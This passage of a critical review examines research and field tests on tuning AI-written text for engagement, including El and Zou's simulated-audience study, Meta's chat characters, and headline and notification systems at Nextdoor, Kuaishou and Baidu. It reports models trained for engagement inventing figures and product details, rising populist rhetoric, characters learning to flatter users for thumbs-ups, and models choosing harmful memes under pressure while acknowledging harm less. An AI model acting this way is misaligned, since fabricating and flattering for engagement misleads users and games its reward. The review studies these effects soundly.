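All four models trained with text feedback ended between 4.8% and 5.7%, wherever they started. Perhaps they all learned the same habits from their shared teacher, gpt-4o-mini, including how many figures to put in a post. This is a guess, but it would explain Llama's improvement, which a simple trade-off between likes and truth does not.

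The evidence on unsafe encouragement is weak. Qwen's 16.3% increase amounts to about three posts in 1,024, and three runs of the probe on the untrained model gave rates from 1.37% to 1.95%. With the demographic audience, the rate fell in three of the four trained models.

Unsupported numbers can't explain most of Qwen's success either. Even if all 49 flagged posts had won every comparison, they would contribute at most 2.4 of the 7.5 excess points (4.79% of posts, each with a lead of 50 points). The rest must come from something else, such as livelier wording, so a developer could probably filter out the flagged posts and keep most of the gain. The word "bargain" suggests that winning requires a trade-off, which these figures don't establish.

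It also isn't certain that the audience's taste caused the increase. Fine-tuning can change a model's accuracy whichever drafts it learns from, and the paper compares trained models with untrained ones. A copy trained on randomly chosen drafts would help separate the two effects. The competition was also limited, since each generator learned from pairs of drafts and no rival company adjusted its own model in response. El and Zou's warning about a race to the bottom is therefore an economic argument about what companies would do with such models, and the experiment supports only one part of it.

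### What the probes count

In one of the paper's examples, the source article reported that a bombing targeting the Hazara Shiite community in Quetta, Pakistan, had killed at least 78 people. The paper doesn't specify whether the model was Qwen or Llama. Before training, the model's post mentioned a deadly explosion but gave no figures. After rejection fine-tuning, the post correctly gave 78 dead and 180 injured. After text feedback, it gave a death toll of 80.

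El and Zou regard even an error of two deaths as serious in crisis reporting. It is certainly an error, although "at least 78" doesn't rule out 80 and many readers would call it rounding. The example also suggests how the rate could rise even if the audience doesn't prefer falsehoods. A post without figures can't get a figure wrong, so if readers reward concrete detail, a generator will include more of it and make more mistakes, which is close to causal Goodhart.

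The disinformation probe flags a correct calculation if the result isn't in the article, but misses an invented quotation that contains no number. The sales probe checks whether a pitch recommends, justifies or plays down unfair or deceptive business conduct, not whether the pitch is true. El and Zou nevertheless use it to find misrepresentation, such as a trained model describing a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone.

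To validate the probes, the researchers labelled 100 examples by hand, ten positive and ten negative for each probe. On social media posts, the disinformation probe correctly classified nine of the ten positives and nine of the ten negatives. The probe for unsafe encouragement missed four of its ten positives. The sample is too small to show whether a probe wrongly flags 0.5% or 2% of clean posts, a difference almost as large as Qwen's entire starting rate. A constant error wouldn't create a false increase, but it would change the size of the percentages.

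None of the probes measures user welfare. Nobody asked the characters or any real readers whether they were glad to have read a post or would want more like it. The experiment provides evidence about accuracy and possible harm to others, but little about what users want for themselves. Engagement here means that a reader chose one post over another, which differs from a like on a real feed, where a reader can ignore both.

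### Sales, elections and the abstract

The abstract of El and Zou pairs each gain with a harm, but only in the social media figures are both from the same model. It reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. In the detailed results, the sales gain is for Llama after rejection fine-tuning, when misrepresentation rose by 5.7%. The 14.0% rise is for Llama after text feedback, when misrepresentation went from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%. The "increase in sales" is an excess win rate of 6.3 points among simulated shoppers who had to buy one of two products.

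For elections, the abstract reports a 4.9% gain in vote share alongside 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. The gain comes from Llama with text feedback, while both harms come from Qwen with rejection fine-tuning, which gained only 2.4 points. Llama's 4.9-point gain came with 26.2% more disinformation and 8.5% more populist rhetoric. Quoting the abstract's figures as the harms that came with that gain therefore understates the rise in disinformation and overstates the rise in populism.

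Populist language was the most consistent harm, increasing for both models with both audiences and both training methods. With the film characters as the audience, the share of Qwen's campaign statements containing it rose from 26.7% to about 30%. The probe flags phrases such as "take back" and "the system is broken", and some of these statements may be faithful to their candidates. In one biography in the data, for example, the candidate promises to fight regulations that are "crushing small businesses". El and Zou count populism as misalignment because it can oversimplify issues and deepen hostility, which is a contestable judgement about politics.

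El and Zou tested only the sales task with real people. Forty participants each read about 25 pairs of product descriptions, one from the untrained model and one from the trained model, and said which would make them more likely to buy. After El and Zou removed two people who failed attention checks, 925 choices remained. Of these, 520 (56.2%) favoured the trained model, close to the simulated result of 55.9% for the same task.

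The statistical test treats all 925 choices as independent, although they come from 38 people and 49 products. If answers about the same product correlate at 0.1, the standard error grows from 1.6 points to about 2.7. The preference would still probably be real, but much less certain than the reported p-value of 0.00016 implies. Participants also judged the pitches' appeal rather than their truth. The result supports the claim that a simulated audience can teach a model to write more appealing pitches, but it does not show whether people would reward the false ones or whether the effect extends to news posts.

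No independent replication seems to have appeared. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) cites the result as a case of Goodhart's law and reports something similar in a different setting, where simulated agents adapted to use less text and also became less accurate. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that training chatbots for immediate user satisfaction weakened the link between the facts they had and the claims they made.

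El and Zou also stress that the harms appeared despite the instruction to stay faithful. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) tests six wordings of such an instruction, including a polite request, a strict command and an ethical appeal, in a simulated marketplace where language models compete as merchants. Under pressure to win sales, the merchants still made up product details in 43% to 93% of cases, depending on the model and the wording, compared with 82% to 99% without any honesty instruction. Only a warning that described a penalty to the merchant's reputation helped substantially, and it worked only on the stronger models. These rates are much higher than in El and Zou's experiment, where about 95% of trained Qwen's posts passed the number check, so the strength of the competitive pressure in the prompt probably matters a great deal.

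### Other generators tuned for predicted engagement

Before El and Zou, Coppolillo, Cinus and colleagues (2024), in *Engagement-Driven Content Generation with Large Language Models*, had used a formula as the audience. Each user in their simulated network has an opinion between 0 (against) and 1 (in favour). A user who sees a post engages with it if its leaning is close enough to their own opinion, and their followers then see it too. A reinforcement-learning algorithm rewards the generator with

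reward = √(readability score × number of users who engaged)

The generator learned to match the prevailing opinion, so a network that mostly disliked a topic got negative posts about it.

Much of this follows from the formula. Suppose that 60 users hold an opinion of 0.2 and 40 hold an opinion of 0.8, and that everyone can see every post. If people accept posts within 0.2 of their own view, a post at 0.2 engages 60 users and a balanced post at 0.5 engages nobody. If they accept posts within 0.35, the balanced post engages all 100. A generator trained on the narrow-minded network will therefore favor one side, while one trained on the tolerant network earns more engagement with balanced posts. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can find what an audience rewards, but the researchers chose that reward, and their formula does not measure whether a post is true.

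Qian, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Designed to Spread*, instead simulated the audience with a predictor trained on retweets and replies on X. It estimated how widely a message would spread among film fans or people interested in the Paris Olympics. A small network then learned to choose which edits GPT-4 should make, such as adding emotion, storytelling or practical advice. The network's reward combined the gain in predicted spread with the new text's similarity in meaning to the original. Predicted spread rose by an average of 20.7% across 40 Olympics messages.

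The researchers had picked the 40 messages with the lowest predictions out of 200, which left plenty of room for improvement, and plain rewriting by GPT-4 already achieved 14.0%. In a test with 100 X users, participants preferred to share the rewritten text over the original 64% of the time, but some of that preference may be for GPT-4's polish rather than anything the network learned.

*From Latent Influence to Language* (Lei, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, describes a system that identifies which features would make a post spread in a given community and describes them in words. A language model then rewrites an advertisement to match, and the system keeps the best of several versions. Predicted spread rose by 16.5% among film fans and 40.7% among followers of SpaceX, compared with 4.5% and 12.0% for the earlier method. Similarity to the original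 advertisement was about 0.78, down from about 0.86, on a scale where 1 means identical. Fifty film fans preferred to share the new version over the earlier method's in 64% of comparisons.

The same paper includes a clear example of best-of-n selection. A language model with no information about the audience rewrote each advertisement. Among film fans, a single rewrite raised predicted spread by just 0.6%, while generating six and keeping the one with the highest prediction raised it by 8.0%. For the SpaceX community, the gain rose from 2.7% with one draft to 23.8% with the best of ten. Some of this increase is surely regressional Goodhart, because the researchers used the same predictor, with the same errors, to choose the winners and to grade them.

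Neither paper measured accuracy or harm, but one of Lei and colleagues' examples suggests that optimisation may make text less accurate, though a single advertisement proves little. The original advertisement, for a fictional retirement planning service, said that 89% of clients reported feeling more confident within 30 days. Plain rewriting kept that claim. The earlier method's version said that 89% felt "empowered and ready to take on their next chapter", and the new system's version said that they felt "calmer and more confident". Both optimised versions attributed feelings to clients that they hadn't reported. Such a change barely affects a similarity score, and El and Zou's number probe would miss it because 89% is in the source.

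A generator may also favour harmful content without any training on engagement. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), Sakib, Haque and colleagues gave ten existing models a news event, a set of real memes about it and a choice of online communities. The models picked a meme to post and earned simulated "karma", modelled on Reddit's upvotes. When the researchers told the models that they had to reach a karma target to stay in the game, the share of harmful picks rose by 14.8 percentage points on average. It rose for all ten models, including from 39% to 61% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and from 37.5% to 45.5% for Qwen3-8B, the model El and Zou trained. GPT-5.1's percentages match 9 and 14 picks out of 23, so the results for single models are probably based on few decisions.

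The models also acknowledged harm less often under pressure. When they judged 92 of the memes outside the game, they called 88% harmful, but they acknowledged harm for only 53% of the same memes while playing.

The researchers wrote an advantage for harmful memes into the rules, so these results don't show that such memes get more upvotes. In 70% of cases, a harmful meme had the highest base karma when posted to a sympathetic community, with a 30% risk of removal. The models weren't told this, only that moderators might remove harmful memes, so their choices suggest that they expected edgy content to do well. Often it didn't, as six of the ten models had a lower return on their investments under pressure, and the more ethical agents finished higher overall in tournaments.

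### How far simulated readers resemble real ones

El and Zou defend simulation partly by citing Hewitt and colleagues, who had GPT-4 predict the results of 70 survey experiments. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.85. Individuals are much harder to predict. *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (2026) compared simulated survey respondents with real ones in two American surveys and one South Korean survey. For GPT-5.1, the correlation between simulated and real answers was 0.19 to 0.43 for belief in misinformation and 0.10 to 0.25 for sharing it.

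The two findings are compatible because errors about individuals can cancel out in an average. A generator trained on majority votes depends only on the average, and the human test of sales pitches suggests that gpt-4o-mini can get this about right. But the results were weak for sharing, the behaviour that matters most here. If simulated readers misjudge who would share a false claim, they are a poor guide to whether false claims win likes.

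Twenty film characters don't represent any real public, and *Training For Engagement Can Degrade Alignment*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls their small number a significant limitation. Adding more characters might not help much, because a single model writes all their votes, so its quirks affect them all. El and Zou say a simulated audience may favour text in its own style. One of their side experiments is consistent with this possibility. When they trained gpt-4o-mini, the model that simulates the audience, on text feedback from the film characters, its win rate on social media fell by one point, perhaps because it was already writing what its simulated readers liked.

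Forced choices also differ from a real feed because a character who dislikes both posts must still reward one. The generator learns which post is less bad, but not that the reader would have scrolled past both. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), by contrast, simulated Twitter users see a feed and can like, comment, repost or follow only when a post interests them. Tests against real behaviour can also omit the option of doing nothing. In *Can LLMs Simulate Social Media Engagement?* (2025), the models had to predict whether a user would retweet, quote or rewrite a popular post.

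Simulated readers also can't check facts unless someone gives them the source. The characters in El and Zou's experiment saw two posts and no article, so they couldn't tell that 80 deaths should have been 78. El and Zou suggest that real users might punish fabrications because they bring outside knowledge, and that training on their feedback could do less damage. That is plausible for a famous event, where angry experts reply to the post, but most readers of an ordinary post are about as unable to spot errors as the characters were.

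A single vote also doesn't capture the effects of reading posts over time. The characters don't lose an evening to the feed, tire of a style they have seen fifty times, or leave the platform. The harms in the Kleinberg model come from reading one post after another, so an experiment with isolated pairs of posts can't detect them, however good the role-playing is.

Records of real behaviour can improve the simulation. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trains a simulator on logs from a Chinese platform, selected from 636 million actions by 2.5 million users. The simulator uses up to 150 steps of a user's history to predict whether they will like, share, save or dislike the next item, and what they might write in a comment. Dislikes provide some negative feedback, which a forced choice lacks. Such a simulator could considerably narrow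 the prediction gap, but not the welfare gap.

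## Field tests of headlines, notifications and advertisements chosen for clicks

### Upworthy's headlines

Publishers tested text on readers long before language models could write it. Upworthy, an American website founded in 2012 to spread viral stories, randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same story and compared the click-through rates. Editors commonly had to propose 25 headlines for a story, and the site tested the most promising ones. This was best-of-n selection among headlines written by people and scored by readers' clicks.

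In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) analysed 12,448 of these tests, covering 53,699 headlines and about 2.8 million clicks. They counted positive and negative words using a standard word list, and compared only headlines for the same story, so that bad news wasn't compared with good news. In a headline of average length (about 15 words), each extra negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. The average click-through rate was 1.39%, so a negative word added about three clicks per 10,000 views.

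Headlines for one story often differed by much more than that. For a story about a little girl and five cartoons, a headline ending "But It Still Crushed Me" had a click-through rate of 1.10%, compared with 0.66% for one that mentioned the cartoons. Both contain a negative word, but the more successful headline doesn't reveal the story's subject. Some of these differences are luck. The average headline in the sample received about 52 clicks, and chance alone typically moves such a count by about 14%. Even if four headlines were equally good, the luckiest would beat the group's average by about that much. This is an example of regressional Goodhart. Researchers can see the effect of a single negative word only by pooling thousands of tests.

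The finding that negative headlines attract more clicks has held up well. Matias (2024), who helped publish the archive of Upworthy's tests, reports that a caching fault probably spoiled the random assignment in 22% of them. Robertson and colleagues repeated their analysis without the suspect tests and got nearly identical results. *A Comment on "Negativity Drives Online News Consumption"* (Reiss and Roggenkamp, 2025) replaced their word list with two language models that classified tone by meaning. Negative headlines still attracted more clicks, but positive ones no longer attracted fewer.

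The archive records views and clicks, but not whether readers believed a story or were glad they had opened it. Robertson and colleagues explicitly make no claim about readers' experience. They found that words of sadness raised clicks, words of joy and fear lowered them, and words of anger had no clear effect, which doesn't fit the idea that outrage always attracts more clicks. Headlines also got fewer clicks later in the site's life, perhaps because the style had lost its novelty. A single headline test can't detect that kind of fatigue.

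Researchers now use the same records with language models. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) includes a prompt in which a model picks which of two Upworthy headlines got the higher click-through rate. In another, a model infers from winning headlines what kind of Facebook reader clicked on them, including what turns that reader off. Clicks are poor evidence of what turns readers off, because the data don't distinguish someone who found a headline repellent from someone who never noticed it.

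### Nextdoor's subject lines

Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, sends emails that each feature one post. The subject line used to be the post's first few words. *Let AI Entertain You* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes what happened when the company let ChatGPT write it instead. In the paper's main example, the old line was cut off after "There is a petition in Papillion to try and get". ChatGPT's line, "Support backyard chickens in Papillion, NE!", got only 56% of the old line's click-through rate.

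Zeng and colleagues think ChatGPT's line sounded like marketing. It may also have lost clicks because it was informative. The old line stopped before the point, so people had to open the email to find out what the petition was for. ChatGPT's line told them, so some of those who didn't click may have had no interest in chickens and saved time by skipping the email.

The company then trained a reward model on clicks. For each post, some users received the post's first words as the subject line and others received ChatGPT's line. The researchers kept only posts with at least 300 sends and click-through rates that differed by more than about 10% between the two lines. That left about 50,000 examples, and ChatGPT's line had the higher rate in 40% of them. They fine-tuned a small version of GPT-3 to answer whether a subject line was engaging, and used the probability of a "yes" as the line's score.

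In the live system, ChatGPT extracts a line from the post, the reward model scores both that line and the post's first words, and the higher-scoring text goes in the email. The system stores the result because an average post is sent 600 times. It also checks the reward model's predictions against new clicks every day and retrains the model if accuracy falls by more than 10%.

The reward model picked the winner in 67% of pairs. This is only modestly better than always choosing the post's first words, which would have been right about 60% of the time if the test pairs split like the training pairs. When the model preferred ChatGPT's line, users agreed 67% of the time, but it identified only 37% of the cases where ChatGPT's line was better. Together, these figures imply that it chose ChatGPT's line in just over a fifth of pairs.

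Compared with the old subject lines, those ChatGPT wrote freely reduced sessions (visits to Nextdoor) by 6.5%, and those it extracted from the post reduced them by 2.8%. Sessions rose only when the reward model chose between the extracted line and the post's first words, which increased sessions by 1%, weekly active users by 0.4% and advertising revenue by 1%.

The reward model scored the best of five ChatGPT lines 42% higher than a single line, but choosing from more lines did not convincingly raise engagement further in a live test. Zeng and colleagues suspect that a technical difference between the groups added noise. Regressional Goodhart also predicts this result when a reward model with many errors chooses from more lines.

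One example from Zeng and colleagues is a post about a health alert. ChatGPT's line gave the alert's main content, while the post's first words conveyed its urgency. The reward model chose the first words, which Zeng and colleagues attribute to the greater pull of urgency. Somebody who only skims an inbox would have learned more from ChatGPT's line. But urgency may lead people to open a warning they need to read in full, and click counts don't show whether a reader needed the full warning or only its main content.

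In other examples, the more informative line won. Users preferred a line about a condo fire to "Friends of ours!", and a line about an escaped gunman to a bare web address. Choosing lines by clicks can therefore remove useless text as well as favor lines that tease.

All the reported gains are in visits, active users and revenue, which are the platform's measures. Zeng and colleagues hoped that the reward model would also help keep out misleading lines, but they trained it only on clicks, so a misleading line that got people to open the email counted as a success. The instruction to stay close to the user's own words probably did more to prevent such lines. Zeng and colleagues did not report how accurate the chosen lines were or whether readers regretted opening the emails. In a longer account of the company's work, *Large Language Models for Social Networks*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024)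 write that engagement tasks pose "no evaluation challenge" because the company can use engagement metrics, but this is true only if engagement is the goal.

### Meta's advertisements

Meta used clicks to train the text generator itself, whereas Nextdoor used them to choose between finished lines. Jiang and colleagues call Meta's method reinforcement learning with performance feedback, and the resulting model AdLlama. They started with a small version of Llama 2 Chat, Meta's open model, and first trained it to imitate advertisements that a larger model or hired writers had rewritten. The control model in the experiment had the imitation training but not the reinforcement learning.

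From 16 February to 25 April 2024, Jiang and colleagues randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers one model or the other. Advertisers with AdLlama had a click-through rate of roughly 3.3% instead of 3.1%, a relative increase of 6.7%. The p-value was 0.0296, so if the models were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 3% of the time. The gain is probably real, but its size is very uncertain, since the standard error in the paper implies a 95% confidence interval from 0.7% to 13%. Because the trial compared AdLlama with another AI model, it doesn't establish that AdLlama writes better than people.

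Advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5% more variations of their text, 19.9 on average instead of 16.8, although the number of advertisements hardly changed. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers were more satisfied with the suggestions. But more versions also give Meta's delivery system more to choose from, so part of the 6.7% gain may come from having more texts rather than better ones. An experiment that fixed the number of versions could separate these effects.

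The paper describes the gain as a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment, but it reports only clicks, not purchases. If people who clicked became 6.3% less likely to buy, the extra clicks would produce no extra sales. Jiang and colleagues discuss only the advertisers' satisfaction. They didn't measure whether the advertisements were truthful, whether buyers were happy with what they bought, or whether people wished they had scrolled past.

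### Tests at Kuaishou, Baidu and Mercari

Several newer systems combine AI writing with selection by clicks. *PushGen* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes how Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, writes the notifications that invite people to watch a video. One model describes the video in words, a second writes notifications in styles such as suspense, emotion and practical advice, and a reward model chooses among them. The reward model learned from small live tests of different texts for the same video. It picked the text with the higher click-through rate in 74% of pairs, ranging from 70% where the rates were closest to 79% where they were furthest apart.

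The new texts replaced 85% of the notifications that an earlier AI system had written, and the click-through rate on those rose by 14.08%. The number of people using the app each day rose by 0.067%, though most of them would presumably have opened it anyway. Bie and colleagues warn that poor notifications lead people to turn notifications off or delete the app, but they report neither outcome.

They also explored training the writer with reinforcement learning but decided against it for now. The names of pop idols and specific numbers strongly affect clicks, so a generator rewarded for clicks can learn to include them whether or not they fit the video. This resembles the rise in unsupported numbers in Qwen's posts in El and Zou's experiment, but here the concern comes from a company with real click data and a commercial reason to want more clicks.

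Another Kuaishou test, reported by Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) in *PushDualGen*, did record whether users objected. Over 14 days and about 150 million users, clicks rose by 0.43% and the rate of explicit dislikes fell from 0.053% to 0.033%. But the new system changed which videos Kuaishou recommended. *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* (2026), a review of AI-written notifications, notes that nobody can credit a click gain to language alone if targeting improved at the same time. The same applies to a drop in dislikes.

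The most direct evidence that clicks and accuracy can conflict comes from Baidu, another Chinese company. In *Generate to Explore, Select to Exploit*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write several headlines for each item in a feed. The model was rewarded for predicted clicks, faithfulness to the content, difference from the original headline and variety among the new ones. A second model then chose a headline for each user. When the researchers removed the faithfulness reward, the predicted-click score rose from 11.38 to 12.79, while a score for how well the content supported the headline fell from 80 to 47. No users saw the unfaithful headlines, so real clicks might have risen less than the reward model predicted. In examples from *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026), rewrites made without a control against clickbait similarly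 turned to withheld information, exaggeration and provocative questions.

Chen and colleagues tested the full system, with the faithfulness reward, on a feed with about 100 million daily users. Compared with the original headlines, it raised click-through rate by 2.57% and dwell time, the time users spent, by 0.87%. They take the rise in dwell time as evidence that users were satisfied and that the headlines weren't clickbait. Dwell time is only slightly better evidence of this than clicks alone. If it means each user's total, it grew more slowly than clicks did, so the average click led to less reading than before. People can also spend a long time on something they later regret, as in the models of moreish content.

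Jobson, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *Using item recommendations and LLMs in marketing email titles*, compared clicks with purchases. They emailed more than a million people who had recently stopped opening the app of Mercari, a Japanese marketplace for second-hand goods. Half received a fixed title naming one recommended item, and half received a title that OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote around a theme. The model worked from a prompt and had not been trained on clicks. The generated titles raised clicks on items inside the emails by 24%, although the same system chose the items for both groups. They raised the share of people who opened the email by only 0.46%, which wasn't statistically significant. Jobson and colleagues suggest that the new titles gave people a clearer idea of the contents. This would help readers, because the people who opened the emails would be the ones with a use for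 them.

The overall share of people who bought something didn't rise, but the reported figures imply a margin of error of about nine percent in either direction, so the test could have missed a sizeable gain or loss. Jobson and colleagues had people check 1,000 sample titles before the launch. They list unsubscribing among the things they measured but omit it from their table of results.

### When more clicks are good for readers

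There is a good case that these click gains helped readers. In most of the tests the content behind the text stayed the same, so better wording mainly helped people find it. Opening a post takes a few seconds, while missing news of a fire next door could do much more harm. People who feel misled by the emails can stop opening them, yet Nextdoor's weekly active users increased. Attractive text also doesn't have to be less accurate. With the faithfulness reward, Baidu's model scored higher on both predicted clicks and faithfulness than a version trained only to imitate successful headlines.

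This argument assumes that the extra clicks are about as worthwhile as the ones the old text would have attracted. A teasing line can bring in people who would have ignored the post if they had known what it was about. Suppose that 1,000 people receive an email with one of two subject lines:

| Subject line | Clicks | Glad they opened it | Sorry they opened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 30 | 24 | 6 |
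| Teasing | 50 | 30 | 20 |

The teasing line gets 67% more clicks than the plain one. It leaves 25% more people glad they clicked, but more than three times as many sorry they did. Because it adds six good clicks and 14 bad ones, readers as a group benefit only if the harm from a bad click is less than 43% of the benefit from a good one. That is plausible when a bad click wastes ten seconds, but much less so when an advertisement leads to a purchase that the buyer regrets.

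The example also shows why researchers would have to survey a random sample of everyone who received the email, not only the people who clicked. Among those who clicked, the share who were glad falls from 80% to 60%, which looks like a clear loss even if readers as a group gained. A survey of only those people would also miss anyone who learned all they needed from an informative subject line and so didn't click.

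No field test of click-selected text published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have reported both clicks and readers' own judgments. A company could run one without much difficulty by randomly assigning users to plain or click-selected text for several months, so that the novelty wears off. It could then ask both groups whether the messages had been worth receiving, and have reviewers compare the text with the content it promoted without knowing which system wrote it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in satisfaction from 80% to 77%, the company would need about 2,900 answers from each group. If one person in fifty replied, that would take about 150,000 invitations per group, a small fraction of the nearly 85 million users Nextdoor had when it ran its test. Companies could provide part of the answer without a survey by publishing how many people unsubscribe or turn off notifications, which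 they already record.

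## Field tests of chat characters and of thumbs-up training

The developer of a chat character can count every further message from a user as a success, whereas a notification is meant to get only a single tap. Developers can also collect reactions, such as hearts and thumbs-ups, and train the next model on them. Meta, OpenAI and a smaller company, Chai Research, have described what happened when they tried these methods on real users.

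### Meta's chat characters

Users of Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger can create and share AI characters. *CharacterFlywheel* covers 15 versions of the model that writes the characters' replies, built between January 2024 and April 2025. Meta released the last eight after the public launch in July 2024.

For each version, the team updated its reward model with annotators' choices between replies in recent conversations, trained the generator on the highest-scoring of several drafts, and then applied reinforcement learning. It then compared the new version with the current one in a seven-day A/B test, usually giving each 10% of traffic.

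The tests measured engagement breadth and engagement depth. Breadth is the share of days on which a user engaged with the characters, averaged over everyone in the group. Depth is the average amount of engagement, apparently messages sent, among users who engaged at all that week. If users had been active two days a week, an 8.8% gain in breadth would add about one active day a week for every six users.

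The table shows each version's gains and the share of prompts on which its reply scored higher with the reward model than the previous version's did. "Internal" prompts come from chats with Meta's staff and contractors.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Reward model win rate, user prompts | Reward model win rate, internal prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| V9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
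| V10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| V11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| V12 | +0.1% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| V13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| V14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| V15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

The two headline figures, 8.8% for breadth and 19.4% for depth, come from different versions. The team also says that seven of the eight versions improved on both measures, but by these estimates only six did. For four (V10, V11, V13 and V14), the confidence intervals exclude zero on both measures.

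Depth can rise without anyone chatting more, because it leaves out people who stop using the characters. Suppose that 50 light users each send ten messages a week and 50 heavy users each send 50, for an average of 30. If a new version drives away ten of the light users, the average rises to 32.2. Breadth would normally fall in that case, but it rose along with depth for V11, V13 and V14, so the loss of light users is unlikely to explain their large gains in depth.

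Some of the growth came from images. Letting users ask a character for an image raised breadth by 1.7% in V9's test, roughly all of that version's gain. In V10 the characters also began to send images unprompted, which the team considers the main reason for that version's gain in breadth.

### Why version 12 failed

V12 had the best reward-model scores on user prompts of any version so far, beating its predecessor 70.7% of the time. On internal prompts it won only 43.7% of the time, and in the live test engagement depth fell by 2.9%. The confidence interval for that change runs from about −5.6% to −0.2%, so the drop is probably real but may be small. The team attributes these results to over-optimisation, meaning that training had pushed the generator towards replies that the reward model scored highly but unreliably.

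The reward models also became outdated quickly. One trained on comparisons up to September 2024 picked the annotators' preferred reply in 61% of September's interactive chats but only 51% of December's, barely better than chance. Adding new data restored some accuracy each time. Fresh prompts also helped the generator. Training the same starting model on conversations with the latest version, rather than older ones, gave 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth.

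After V12, the team decided to keep reward-model win rates below 65%, and ideally around 60%, and to treat a large gap between the user and internal win rates as a warning. The table supports the second rule better than the first. V10, V11 and V14 each exceeded 65% on one set of prompts, and all three did well with users. The team writes that V13 to V15 stayed within the limit, but V14 reached 68.1% and had the largest gain in breadth of any version. V12 stands out more for the 27-point gap between its two win rates, since the next largest gap, V14's, was about 11 points. Only one of the eight versions failed, so the table is weak evidence for any exact threshold.

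The team also concluded that its auxiliary models of user behaviour were unsuitable as direct targets for reinforcement learning. People often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the character thanks them or wishes them good night, so a generator trained on thumbs-ups learns to flatter. People rarely give a thumbs-up to a clarifying question, even when it leads to a better answer two messages later, so the generator learns to give a long answer straight away.

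Thumbs-ups are more common in some kinds of chat than in others, so a model can predict them from the kind of chat, such as romantic role-play, without evaluating the reply. It can also rely on whether the user already seemed happy. The team therefore used behaviour only to help choose drafts for training. The two signals they kept were a thumbs-up and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes.

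### What Meta's repairs improved

Limiting the win rate, comparing two sets of prompts and refreshing the data all address the prediction gap but not the welfare gap, because the system is still optimized for more active days and more messages.

Other changes are closer to what users would ask for. The share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in V2 to 5.8% in V8, in chats where testers mildly challenged the model. On a broader set of prompts it fell less, from about 27% to 16%. Refusals of harmless requests also became less common, though the reported rates differ widely. In the main text, the rate on user prompts falls from over 20% to under 5%, while the appendix lists 48.8% for V9 and 20.4% for V15.

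Few people want a character that lectures them or refuses an innocent request, so these changes probably served both users and Meta. But the training also made the characters overuse "OMG", "LOL" and "mind blown", which each appeared in roughly 3% to 4% of replies until the team filtered repetitive phrases out of the training data.

Annotators judged which reply was more engaging, and the live tests counted activity for a week. The team reports no measure of user welfare, such as loneliness, mood, or whether users were glad of the time they had spent. Users would have raised engagement depth whether they enjoyed a long story or stayed up too late with a character they had meant to close.

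### Rewarding longer conversations

Chai Research tried a simpler version of this approach before Meta began work on its characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a chatbot app whose model the researchers had fine-tuned on novels. For each message, the model wrote four replies, and a small reward model chose which one to send. They trained one reward model to predict whether the user would keep chatting, a second to predict whether the user would accept the reply without asking for another, and a third to predict both. For 30 days, each new user then chatted with a version of the app that used one of these reward models or none.

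| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations the most had the smallest effect on whether people came back. Asking for another reply is a mild complaint, so avoiding complaints seems to have kept more users than prolonging each chat. Avoiding complaints also helped in another of Chai's tests, where a reward model that learned to avoid replies rated one or two stars out of four lengthened conversations by 9.8%, while one that aimed for four stars had no clear effect.

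The results fit the argument that a company that wants to keep its users has a reason to serve them better. Chai's model was weak by later standards, and many of the replies it learned to avoid were presumably incoherent or dull, so its users may well have benefited. But Irvine and colleagues treat long conversations and return visits as evidence of enjoyment, and they report no independent measure of whether users were better off.

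Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, studied how such selection changes the replies. They used 3.1 million messages that people had sent to BlenderBot, an earlier Meta chatbot, to train classifiers that predict several reactions. For each conversation, BlenderBot wrote 20 replies and a classifier picked the best. Crowdworkers compared that reply with BlenderBot's ordinary one, and a language model checked it for undesirable features.

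| Signal used to choose the reply | Wins minus losses against ordinary reply | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary BlenderBot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| User replies | −1 point | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| User replies with at least 20 words | +12 points | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| User replies joyfully, with at least 5 words | +9.5 points | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Selecting replies for whether they got any answer made them more controversial and unfriendly, and raters liked them no better. Pang and colleagues suggest that these replies provoked people into answering again. Selecting for joyful answers halved the rate of controversial replies. Selecting on some signals also led to more questions, a few of them off topic, which are another way to keep a conversation going.

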